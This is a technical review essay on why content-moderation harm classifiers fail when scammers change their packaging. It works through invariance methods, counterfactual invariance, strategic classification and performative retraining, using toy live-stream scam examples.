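Rewriting experiments can prove that a harm classifier has a weakness. If changing a post's presentation makes the classifier miss it, though people still recognise it as harmful, the classifier was relying on something other than the harm. These experiments don't show how often platforms face such rewrites, which depends on what real adversaries know, what resources they have and what they are trying to gain.

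In some respects, the simulated adversary has an easier task than a real spammer. In the test by Jian and colleagues, it learned the moderator's reasons for each decision and could try again without being punished. A real spammer usually learns only that a post has disappeared, and may lose the account too. The moderator also stayed the same for all twelve rounds, while a platform can update its classifier or treat repeated attempts as a warning sign. Theoretical models of adaptation include a penalty for each change, which these experiments set close to zero.

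Real adversaries can also work for months, copy whatever succeeds for others and move part of the scheme into an image, a voice call or a second account. They can see whether victims respond, so they do not need a model to estimate whether the message is still clear. The most realistic figure in the study may be the 38.4% of original posts that the large models missed, since people disguised those posts to get past real platforms. However, the researchers collected only posts that had already escaped moderation, so this figure cannot be used to estimate how much harmful content the models would miss in normal use.

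### Disguised words and new cover stories

Most of these text experiments disguise the wording of a message without changing the message itself. If someone decodes the altered words in a gambling advert, a classifier that recognises the plain version can catch it. But a lottery scam rewritten as a job offer can use standard spelling and ordinary words, which leaves nothing to decode. Better reading of disguised language would therefore help with the altered advert but do little for the rewritten scam.

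Some experiments rewrite whole texts, which brings them closer to a new story. *MANTIS* (2026) introduces a set of news articles that a language model rewrote to change their writing style, their emotional intensity and how strongly they encourage readers to engage. The central claim had to stay the same, and human reviewers found that it did in 58 of 60 sampled pairs. Different articles were vulnerable to different changes. Llama-3.1-8B classified some celebrity-news articles correctly at first and then misclassified them under exactly one of the changes. That change was style for 41 articles, emotion for 42 and engagement for 82. A test with only one kind of rewrite would have missed many of these errors.

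A classifier can score lower after restyling because it raises more false alarms, not only because it misses more harmful content. The comparison in *MANTIS* includes both kinds of error, since the researchers made fake articles look more sober and real ones more sensational. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) suggests that false alarms could be a large part of the total. In that study, neutral rewrites, the kind more useful to a scammer, did little damage to fake-news detectors, while sensational ones cut their accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original value. The suggested explanation is that an alarmist tone makes every article look fake.

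Results for phishing, where a message tricks people into giving up passwords or money, also depend on the method of rewriting, so a detector's result on one kind of rewrite is a poor guide to its result on another. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran ten existing detectors on several collections of machine-written phishing. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The detector ScamLLM scored 0.57 on one collection and 0.01 on another made with a different rewriting procedure, while SpamAssassin, a widely used email filter, scored 0.23 on the first and 0.42 on the second.

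Chen and colleagues also compared the messages that both of their best two detectors caught with those that only one caught. The messages that the weaker detector missed were much less likely to contain urgent language, a mention of logging in or a request for information. A conversational tone made no significant difference. The first three cues are packaging that also helps the scam work, like the job-offer story in live-stream scams.

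Real scams show a similar pattern. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, a 2026 analysis of mobile messaging scams that people reported on Reddit, found that language models often recognised fake postal or toll notices with a link but had trouble with scams that begin as a conversation and wait for a reply. This is evidence about different cover stories in real use, but the comparison is not controlled, because a fake toll notice contains the link that the victim is supposed to follow, while the opening message of a conversational scam may contain nothing harmful yet.

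A controlled test of cover stories would keep the destination and payment method the same and change only the story. Checking the label would be harder than in the existing experiments, because the lottery and the job offer do not mean the same thing and share only an aim that becomes visible later. The test would also need honest job adverts and prize draws. Otherwise, a classifier could get a perfect score by flagging every job offer.

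## What invariance and counterfactual theory guarantee

Rewriting experiments show that classifiers often rely on how harm is presented. Causal methods are designed to remove that reliance during training, and researchers have proved that some of them succeed under certain conditions. Each proof depends on assumptions about how the data was generated, so its value to a platform depends on whether live content fits those assumptions.

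A causal graph represents such an assumption as arrows from causes to effects. In a live-stream scam, the host's intent and the packaging, or chosen story, together produce what viewers see and hear, so an arrow runs from each to the content. Another arrow runs from intent to the label, but none runs from packaging to the label, so replacing a lottery with a job offer changes the content but not the correct label. Intent and packaging are also linked, because scammers pick a story that serves their aim. This link makes lottery talk a predictor of fraud, but scammers can break it by changing stories.

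### A toy case

Suppose half the sessions in a training set are harmful. Talk of a lottery, the packaging cue, appears in 80% of harmful sessions and 10% of harmless ones. An instruction to contact someone outside the platform, the intent cue, appears in 75% of harmful sessions and 25% of harmless ones, because some honest hosts also give out contact details. Within each class, the two cues occur independently. A classifier that flags lottery talk classifies (80 + 90)/2 = 85% of sessions correctly, while one that flags outside contact classifies 75% correctly.

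Scammers then switch to job offers, and only 10% of harmful sessions still mention a lottery. That is the same rate as in harmless sessions, so the lottery classifier's accuracy falls to (10 + 90)/2 = 50%, the same as guessing. The contact classifier's accuracy stays at 75%.

Giving one classifier both cues does not help. In the training data, 73% of sessions that mention a lottery but have no outside contact are harmful, compared with 40% of sessions that have outside contact but don't mention a lottery. With a threshold of 0.5, the best classifier therefore flags exactly the sessions that mention a lottery, and its accuracy also falls from 85% to 50%.

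### Training across environments

Suppose the pooled data come from two weeks, and lottery talk appeared in 90% of harmful sessions in week 1 and 70% in week 2. Pooling the weeks removes this useful difference.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the lottery classifier | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the contact classifier | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Share harmful among sessions without lottery talk | 10% | 25% | 50% |
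| Share harmful among sessions with outside contact | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The meaning of lottery talk changes between the weeks, and the meaning of outside contact does not. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), looks for features of the second kind. It splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns content into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a score. If *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, training solves this problem:

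minimise Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* must be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

In the toy case, a representation that keeps only lottery talk breaks the condition, because the best score for a session without lottery talk differs between the weeks. The two cues have four combinations, and only two ways of grouping those combinations satisfy the condition. One keeps only outside contact, and the other keeps neither cue. A representation that keeps neither cue predicts poorly, so IRM selects the one that keeps outside contact.

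The condition is hard to enforce exactly, since every check involves finding the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, in which Φ produces the score itself and *w* is a single number that multiplies it:

minimise Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of *R*ₑ(*w*Φ) at *w* = 1)²]

If a multiplier other than 1 would lower the loss in an environment, the slope at 1 is not zero and the penalty grows. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

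In the toy case, let harmful sessions have the label +1 and harmless ones −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The best scores from lottery talk alone are 0.78 when it is present and −0.64 when it is absent. Multiplying these scores by 1.12 would minimise the loss in week 1, and multiplying them by 0.87 would minimise it in week 2, so both weeks add to the penalty. The best scores from outside contact alone are 0.5 and −0.5. The ideal multiplier for these is 1 in both weeks, so neither week adds to the penalty. Before the penalty is added, lottery talk has the lower total loss, 0.51 against 0.75, so outside contact has the lower penalised loss only if λ is above about 33.

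Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images of coloured digits, in a setup that closely resembles this case. The label matched the digit's shape 75% of the time in every environment. It matched the digit's colour 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRMv1's settings partly by their test results, which a platform cannot do for a scam that has not appeared yet.

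All of the method's extra information comes from differences between environments, so the choice of environments matters. Packaging must vary between them, so two random halves of a dataset are useless. The relation between intent and label must stay the same, which rules out a split between platforms with different rules. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can also destroy this relation. Splitting sessions by whether they drew complaints would probably do so, because complaints depend on harm.

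If the share of harmful sessions varies between environments, the intent cue fails the IRM condition along with the packaging cue. With equal classes, 75% of sessions with outside contact are harmful, but with ten harmless sessions for each harmful one, as in the Douyin datasets, only 23% are. Resampling every environment to the same ratio would fix this. Qiao and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that new tactics appear continuously on a live platform, without clear boundaries at which analysts could divide the data.

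Risk extrapolation compares losses instead of classifiers. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes a form that penalizes the variance of the loss *R*ₑ across environments. The contact classifier incurs no penalty because its loss is the same in both weeks, while the lottery classifier does incur one. But a good classifier would also incur a penalty if one week's sessions were harder to judge.

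Group-robust training minimises the loss in the worst environment. That would favour the lottery classifier, which scores 80% in its worst week, over the contact classifier, which scores 75% in its worst. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under technical conditions, this kind of training amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses. It therefore protects against new mixtures of the weeks in the data, but not against a week outside their range. The result would change if analysts made scams without a lottery a separate group, because the lottery classifier would score 0% on that group and the contact classifier 75%.

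### The same session in another packaging

IRM compares whole environments. Counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues define in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), concerns single examples. Let *Z* be the factor that should not matter, here the packaging, and let *X*(*z*) be the content that would have appeared if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if, for every pair of values *z* and *z*′,

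*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

A lottery scam and its job-offer version must therefore get identical scores. A platform sees only one of the two versions, so it cannot check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues derived patterns that any invariant predictor's scores must show in ordinary data. Training can penalize departures from the right pattern. This works with data from a single environment, but it requires a record of *Z*, or a stand-in for it, for each example.

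The right pattern depends on whether the content causes the label or the reverse. If the label causes the content, as when a film critic chooses a rating and then writes a review to explain it, scores must be independent of *Z* within each class. Harmful lottery sessions and harmful job-offer sessions must then have the same distribution of scores, and so must harmless sessions of the two kinds. If the content causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful, and *Z* and the label share a hidden cause, scores must be independent of *Z* overall.

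These requirements generally conflict. In the toy case, the contact classifier flags 75% of harmful sessions and 25% of harmless ones whether or not they mention a lottery, so it satisfies the within-class requirement exactly. But it flags 69% of all lottery sessions and 34% of the others, because most lottery sessions are scams. A penalty enforcing the overall requirement would therefore push training away from the classifier that keeps working after the switch to job offers. In Veitch and colleagues' experiments on product reviews, the wrong penalty similarly made a model more sensitive to edits.

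How examples enter the dataset can also create an association. Suppose reviewers see only sessions that mention a lottery or draw a complaint. Every session they see without lottery talk must have drawn a complaint, so lottery talk looks like a sign that a session is harmless. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, distinguish this mechanism from a common cause and show that adjusting for the wrong variable introduces bias. When content causes the label, selection is the only source of the association, and the association is purely spurious, Veitch and colleagues prescribe the within-class penalty. They give no rule for a mixture of selection and common causes, which a platform probably has.

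### When reviewers label what they read

A scammer's aim shapes the session, so a label that recorded that aim directly would stand for a cause of the content. A reviewer decides after seeing the session, so the content causes the reviewer's label. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that this is usually the case when predicting human annotations. They contrast it with predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, where the image did not produce the result. A fraud label based on payment records, unlike one based on watching the stream, would resemble the biopsy result.

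The overall penalty would probably be a mistake for scams, even though it seems to be the right one for reviewed sessions. Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the content that *Z* does not affect is also statistically independent of *Z*. This assumption fails for scams because scammers choose the aim and the story together, so signs of the aim are more common in lottery sessions. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure then discards more information than it needs to, which here would include evidence of intent.

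The within-class penalty looks like the better choice if reviewers usually identify the aim correctly, because the label then closely tracks intent. This inference goes beyond the published theorem. But if reviewers are more likely to call a session fraudulent when it mentions a lottery, the label partly reflects the packaging, and enforcing independence within each class will not remove that influence.

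When the assumptions do hold, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss of any such predictor on new data. This requires the new data to have the same causal graph and the same share of harmful items, so only the non-causal association between packaging and label may differ. The theorem does not guarantee that the predictor will be accurate, or that it will beat one that uses packaging.

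A predictor can also show the right pattern without being invariant. Imagine 100 scams, each of which could be presented as a lottery or as a job offer. A classifier might catch 75 of them in either packaging but miss a different 25 each time. The catch rates would match, yet changing the story would change whether the classifier caught up to 50 of the scams. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap between group patterns and behaviour on individual examples as a basic limit of data in which each example appears in only one version.

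### Too few environments, or too similar

Rosenfeld and colleagues asked how many training environments IRM needs. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while environmental features relate to it differently in each environment. All features are normally distributed, and training data is unlimited. If the content is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor.

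Unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose scams differ from honest sessions by 3 units of lottery talk and 1 unit of countdown timers in week 1, and by 1 and 3 units in week 2. Each cue changes a lot, but their sum differs by 4 units in both weeks. If the random variation is also the same in both weeks, so is the best classifier based on the sum, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) accepts it. A third week with a difference of 1 unit in each cue would expose the problem, because the sum would then differ by only 2 units. Real packaging can vary in hundreds of ways, through scripts, prices, music, gifts and planted comments, and a platform is unlikely to have hundreds of usefully different environments.

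When the content is a non-linear mixture, training on more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores environmental features for content close to the training environments and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because almost no training examples fall in the region where it uses those features. In a sufficiently distant environment, it behaves like an ordinary classifier, and if the environmental features there have the opposite relationship to the label, it misclassifies nearly every example. The proof shows that such predictors exist and score well on the objective, but not that training will find one. Even so, a low training penalty doesn't guarantee that a neural network will work on a new kind of scam. Training environments that covered every kind of packaging would solve the problem, but ordinary training would then probably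 do about as well.

Kamath and colleagues found a different weakness in IRMv1, which appears even in very simple cases. Its single multiplier is a much weaker test than the full condition. In the toy case, a predictor can score sessions 1.08 if they have both cues, 0.25 if they have one and −0.44 if they have neither. Its slope is zero in both weeks, apart from rounding, and its total loss is 0.55, compared with 0.75 for outside contact alone. IRMv1 will therefore not select outside contact alone, however large λ is. Adding weeks with other shares of lottery scams does not help, because this predictor's slope is zero at every share.

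In that example, the predictor is 72.5% accurate after the switch, so it loses little accuracy. The damage is greater in an example by Kamath and colleagues. A stable cue is right 90% of the time, and an unstable one is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test. The test loss is 0.18 for the predictor that uses only the stable cue, 0.28 for ordinary training, and 0.38 for the version of IRM that requires zero slope. Adding any number of training environments in which the unstable cue is right more than 72% of the time does not change the result.

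Full IRM avoids this error, but it can make others. Kamath and colleagues give a case with two invariant predictors, one with the same loss in every environment and one whose loss varies. If the second does better in the training environments, IRM selects it, even though its worst case is worse. Exact invariance is also fragile. In one of their examples with three environments, changing the probabilities by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might, made the zero-slope version score every item 0.

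More encouragingly, they also prove that when a set of parameters controls how the environments differ, and the data depend on those parameters smoothly enough, almost any two different environments are enough to identify which representations are invariant in the full sense. The share of scams that use a lottery is such a parameter, so weeks at 90% and 70% are enough to identify which representations will still be invariant in a week at 10%. The result doesn't cover a story that never appears in training. If no training session mentions a job, the data contain no information about how a model should treat job talk, so no penalty computed from them can correct the model's treatment of it.

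### Many ways to separate two factors

Latent-factor methods are meant to avoid the need for environments by splitting a model's internal vector into a part for intent and a part for packaging. If the only input is unlabelled content, this split is not unique. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, gives the standard proof.

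Two dimensions are enough to see why. Let *a* be the strength of the intent to move viewers off the platform and *b* the strength of the lottery packaging. Suppose they are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2

Suppose content is generated from two independent factors, *a* and *b*, that each follow the standard bell curve. Then *u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. A model can build the same content from either pair, since *a* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *b* = (*u* − *v*)/√2. The two descriptions predict the same sessions, so even unlimited data cannot show which is right. Requiring the factors to reconstruct the content or to be uncorrelated does not help, because both pairs meet both requirements.

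Choosing the wrong factors can produce an incorrect counterfactual. Take a scam with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, so that *u* and *v* are both 1.41. A model that uses *u* as intent and *v* as packaging might keep *u* and set *v* to its average, 0, to represent the same scam in ordinary packaging. The true factors then become *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The model has halved the intent and added lottery packaging, but its training objective counts the two sessions as the same scam.

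The theorem extends this idea beyond bell curves to any independent factors with a probability density. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the general construction, in which changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the proof covers only independent factors, though a similar result probably holds for dependent ones. Intent and packaging are dependent in real scams, but that alone does not make them easier to separate. If *a* and *b* were correlated bell curves, any other mixture of the two would also give a pair of bell curves.

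The result applies only to methods that must work for every possible source of data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads a particular model towards the true factors. Live streams may have such structure, but the reconstruction loss cannot confirm that a model has found the true factors. Confirming this requires a test in which someone knows the true intent and packaging.

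### When the packaging is evidence

Even perfect invariance lowers accuracy in the toy case, from 85% to 75%, while scammers keep using lotteries. If a share *p* of scams mentions a lottery, the lottery classifier's accuracy is (*p* + 0.9)/2, which equals 75% when *p* is 0.6. Ignoring the packaging therefore improves accuracy only once more than 40% of scams don't mention a lottery. A platform that can retrain before then might do better with an ordinary classifier.

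Some of the loss can be permanent. Veitch and colleagues divide content into a part that *Z* does not affect, a part that *Z* affects but that does not influence the label, and a part that *Z* affects and that does influence the label. In their example, enthusiastic reviewers write longer, more detailed reviews, and other readers find the detail helpful. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that detail, even if it is useful on every website. So the best invariant predictor does not always have the best worst-case performance.

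The job-offer story in live-stream scams is packaging, but it is also part of the evidence of fraud. Qiao and colleagues argue that when packaging and intent are this closely connected, enforcing invariance on the observed content can be counterproductive. Analysts choose which parts of a story to ignore by defining *Z*, since the theory does not specify them. Defining *Z* as the whole story discards more evidence than defining it as only the type of prize or job.

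### What extra information restores

The result about rotated factors assumes unlabelled data. A harm label can remove the ambiguity if it depends only on intent. In the two-factor example, *u* and *v* then predict the label equally well, and their sum, which is proportional to *a*, predicts it best. But the content must also show intent clearly. In the toy case, outside contact is an imperfect sign of intent, so lottery talk adds information about the label and ordinary training uses it. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise note that if some predictor makes no errors in any environment, ordinary training can find it, given data from enough environments.

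Rough labels for packaging, such as "lottery", "job offer" or "other", would help more. Analysts could use them to form groups for robust training, to apply the penalties of Veitch and colleagues, or to resample the data until lottery talk was equally common in harmful and harmless sessions. In the toy case, resampling would lower the lottery classifier's training accuracy to 50% and leave the contact classifier's at 75%, so ordinary training would produce the contact classifier. The labels would have to cover harmless sessions as well as scams, and they would not help with a story that is missing from the data.

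Interventions can produce the same balance without a model of how packaging and intent are related. For example, a platform's staff could stage scams and honest streams for training data and assign each one a story at random, so that intent could not influence the story. But the staged scams may be unrealistic, because staff may not imitate how scammers fit a story to their intent, and that fit is present in live traffic.

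Pairs of examples with the same intent and different packaging provide the most direct information. In the rotated example, raising *b* by 1 while holding *a* fixed raises *u* by 0.71 and lowers *v* by 0.71. A linear predictor that scores both members of such a pair equally can depend only on *u* + *v*, and therefore only on intent, so a single pair removes the ambiguity. If packaging has many dimensions, a linear model needs a separate pair for each, and a non-linear model needs pairs throughout the range of content it will classify.

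Pairs of texts with the same aim but different stories also enforce counterfactual invariance on individual examples, rather than only matching patterns across groups. Veitch and colleagues caution that such pairs are hard to obtain and that models may not generalise well from them. Someone also has to confirm that both versions have the same aim. The pairs can only cover stories that somebody thought to write, and scammers who test the retrained classifier will look for ones the pairs leave out.

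## Theory of adversaries who adapt to the classifier

The guarantees for invariance methods assume that differences between environments, such as weeks or platforms, are not caused by the model that analysts train on them. But when scammers respond to enforcement, next week's data depends on which classifier the platform is using. In the toy case, 75% of scams mentioned outside contact in both training weeks, so invariant risk minimisation selected that cue as stable. If the platform was removing sessions for lottery talk in both weeks, scammers had no reason to hide their contact details, but they would have one as soon as the platform switched to a contact classifier. If the share of scams mentioning outside contact then fell to 25%, the same as for honest sessions, the new classifier's accuracy would fall from 75% to 50%. The training data could not have revealed this, because nobody had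 yet enforced against that cue.

Work on strategic classification models an actor's decision to change in response to a classifier. Work on performative prediction models where repeated retraining leads.

### When a change pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game with two moves. A platform publishes a classifier, and the person it judges may then change their features at a cost that both sides know. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier accepts content *x* and −1 if it rejects it, and let *c*(*x*, *y*) be the cost of changing *x* into *y*. The actor chooses the *y* that maximises

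*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

The actor gains 1 − (−1) = 2 from being accepted instead of rejected, so it makes a change only if the change costs less than 2. The platform wants the classifier that will be most accurate after these changes. Accuracy is measured against the original label, because a spammer who rewrites a message is still a spammer.

The same reasoning works with detection probabilities. Suppose a live-stream scam earns 10 if the platform misses it and nothing if the platform catches it. One classifier relies on the scam's packaging and another on its core, the on-air instruction to contact someone outside. Each catches the scam 80% of the time, but only 30% if the scammer changes the cue that classifier relies on. Either change therefore raises the scammer's expected earnings by 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5, and the scammer makes it if it costs less than 5.

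| | No change | New packaging, cost 1 | Changed core, cost 6 | Changed core, cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Expected payoff | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Payoff minus cost | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Against the packaging classifier, the scammer changes the story and detection falls to 30%. Against the other classifier, changing the core would cost 6, so the scammer doesn't change it and detection stays at 80%. Analysts who compared the two classifiers on later data would conclude that the core is a stable cue. Then someone starts selling ready-made accomplice accounts that message viewers privately, and the cost drops to 4. The scammer now changes the core, and that cue fails too. It fails because changing the core became cheaper, even though the relation between intent and harm stayed the same.

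A higher payoff has the same effect as a lower cost. A scam that earns 13 gains 6.5 from changing its core, which exceeds the cost of 6, so scammers change the most profitable scams first. A better classifier can also trigger the change. If the platform raised detection of the unchanged scam from 80% to 95%, the gain from changing the core would rise to 6.5, and detection could fall to 30%.

Platforms can also penalize the scammers they catch. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds audits to the model and treats the chance of detection and the size of the penalty as separate choices. In the example with a core that costs 6 to change, a penalty of 3 makes the expected payoff −0.4 for an unchanged scam and 0.1 for a hidden one, so the scammer hides it. With a penalty of 4, both payoffs are negative and the scammer is better off quitting. A moderate penalty can thus encourage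 evasion that a larger one would prevent. But large penalties also fall on honest hosts whom the classifier flags by mistake, and a scammer who can cheaply replace a banned account loses little from them.

### Choosing cues by their cost

Hardt and colleagues also worked out which features a platform should use when it knows what it costs a spammer to change a message. Let *g*(*x*) be the income a spammer gives up by sending version *x* of a message, so that a version without its link has a high *g*. In the simplest case, changing *x* into *y* costs *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*), or nothing if that is negative. The best classifier then only needs a threshold on *g*. If it accepted one version and rejected another with the same *g*, every spammer with the rejected version would switch at no cost. Features that are free to change are therefore useless, however well they predict spam in the training data.

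Spammers will change their messages to raise their scores by up to 2 if that gets them accepted, so a platform that wants to accept only messages that started above *t* must set the threshold at *t* + 2. Honest users whose messages started between *t* and *t* + 2 must then also change them to be accepted.

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site. Half were spam. They assumed that removing a link or phone number was ten times as hard for a spammer as adding words. With even a little simulated gaming, their classifier was more accurate than a standard linear one, including when they trained it on somewhat inaccurate difficulty values. This is a good argument for relying on intent cues if the values are roughly right. However, the researchers chose the values by judgement, call the exact numbers "rather arbitrary", and calculated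 the spammers' responses from a formula. A real spammer might find it easy to move the link into a picture.

With unrestricted costs, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers local optima.

Most platforms keep their classifiers secret, unlike the platform in the model. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) covers this case with actors who estimate the classifier from examples. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a lasting defence, because outsiders can learn from a classifier's decisions. For example, scammers can see which streams stay up and copy their hosts. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) notes that classification suffers less when people imitate one another. It also notes that most earlier models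 allow only a single response to a single classifier.

*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to people who join a harmful trend, such as election misinformation, while staying within a platform's rules. Each user starts from the post they would sincerely write. Moving towards the trend brings attention, but also a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. If the filter allows a user's sincere post but blocks the one they would like best, they move to the allowed point nearest their preferred post. For example, someone with a sincere post at 0 and a preferred post at 2 will post at 1 if the filter blocks everything above 1. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold that leaves much of the content near the boundary, with a limit on how many users it blocks. Finding the best such filter is NP-hard even for linear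 filters, and they tested their approximation only on synthetic data.

A post that follows a trend halfway may do less harm, but a scam that scores just under the threshold can take as much money as before, so the filter fails when it lets that scam through. Ahmadi and colleagues also assume that the platform knows the trend and has examples from before users adapted to the filter, but a platform has neither when a scam uses a new story.

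### Where repeated retraining leads

Platforms usually respond to new tactics by retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, model this by writing *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a platform uses a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining fits a new model to the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on *D*(θₜ)

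A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again.

For example, suppose a platform gives every lottery session the same score θ, its estimate of the share that are scams. If the score is 0, 90% are scams. Each 0.1 increase in the score lowers that share by 5 percentage points, because some scammers switch to other stories. Retraining with squared-error loss sets the score to the latest share. A first score of 0.90 lowers the share to 45%, the next score of 0.45 raises it to 67.5%, and later rounds settle at 0.60, where the score equals the share.

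If scammers respond twice as strongly, retraining from a score of 0.90 never converges. That score drives every scammer away from lotteries, so the next score is 0. A score of 0 brings them all back, which returns the score to 0.90. A score of 0.45 would be stable, but this cycle never reaches it.

If scammers respond suddenly to a change in the classifier, there may be no stable point. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 if the score θ is at least 0.5 and always 1 if it is lower, as if every scammer stopped using lotteries at the same threshold. Retraining alternates between scores of 1 and 0 and is wrong every time. A score of exactly 0.5 gives the lowest loss and keeps scammers away, but retraining would replace it with 0 because the new data contain no lottery scams.

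Their main theorem gives conditions under which retraining converges to a unique stable point. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ (strong convexity), and its slope must change at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change (joint smoothness). The distribution must also have limited sensitivity: changing the parameters by a distance *d* may move it by at most ε*d*. This measure, the earth mover's distance, is the least average distance that the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining then converges if

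ε < γ/β

For squared error in the lottery example, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. It is 0.5 in the version that settles and 1 in the version that cycles. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is not met. A stable point can exist under weaker conditions: a convex, continuous loss, a closed and bounded set of possible parameters, and any finite sensitivity.

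Content moderation is unlikely to meet the conditions for convergence. Platforms act when a score passes a threshold, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that such thresholds make the distribution jump, so a stable point may not exist. A neural network's loss is also generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses part of this problem by making the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

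*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* describes a more general result by Farina and Perdomo. If a no-regret algorithm deploys a series of models, choosing among them at random is approximately stable, however the distribution responds. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, stable models are close to the best ones when the data distribution responds weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when the distribution responds more strongly, the only stable model can be the worst possible choice.

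The theory also assumes that a model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. This assumption fails if scammers have learned to run a job-offer scam, because they will still know how when the platform brings back an old classifier. Selective labels can also make a bad model stable. If the model scores lottery sessions 0, no reviewer opens them, so retraining gives a score of 0 again even though 90% of them are fraudulent.

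*FraudFox* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system for customer orders that keeps adapting instead of looking for a stable point. It updates the weights of several classifiers as confirmed outcomes arrive, and a separate anti-gaming step sets how much each new outcome counts. This approach needs reliable outcomes, which are harder to get when victims lose their money on another site.

### Gaming the signs and changing the cause

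*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the classifier's prediction but not the true label, from improvement, which changes both. For example, a host who stops sending viewers to a scam site has improved, while one who switches to sending them there by private message has gamed the classifier.

Only a change to a cause of the label can improve the label, but a classifier that ignores the causes can still encourage such a change. In one of their examples, *X* causes the label, the label causes *Z*, and the classifier uses only *Z*. If changing *X* and *Z* together is easier than changing *Z* alone, the actor changes both, and the label improves. A classifier that uses viewer complaints could work this way. Complaints are an effect of fraud, but if a host can't easily silence angry viewers, the easiest way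 to reduce complaints may be to cheat fewer people. If muting viewers is easy, the same classifier encourages gaming.

Whether a change counts as improvement also depends on what the label records. Hiding the invitation to an outside chat is gaming if the label records whether viewers lost money. But if the label records a reviewer's verdict on the session, hiding the invitation may change that verdict and so count as improvement, even though the fraud continues.

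*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) examines how actors' responses to a classifier change the relation between features and labels. If the classifier uses only features that are correlated with the label but do not cause it, the responses change both how common each feature is and what it indicates about the label. If it uses only causes of the label, and these are independent of any unobserved causes, the responses change only how common each feature is.

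In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions, 100 ask viewers for an upfront payment. Of those 100, 90 are scams, as are 90 of the other 900, so the scam rates are 90% and 10%. If the payment is a true cause and half the hosts who ask for it actually stop, both rates stay the same. But if 45 scammers move the request to a private chat instead, the rate falls to 82% among sessions with a visible request and rises to 14% among the rest.

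Causes of the label are therefore not necessarily harder to change than other features. Their advantage is that changing them also changes the label, so the classifier stays correct. This is true of the cause itself, such as taking the payment, but not of the words or links that reveal it. Most of what a harm classifier uses to detect intent is a sign like these, which scammers can change while keeping their aim. The independence condition is also doubtful, since a host may behave innocently on air because accomplices carry out the rest of the scam in private.

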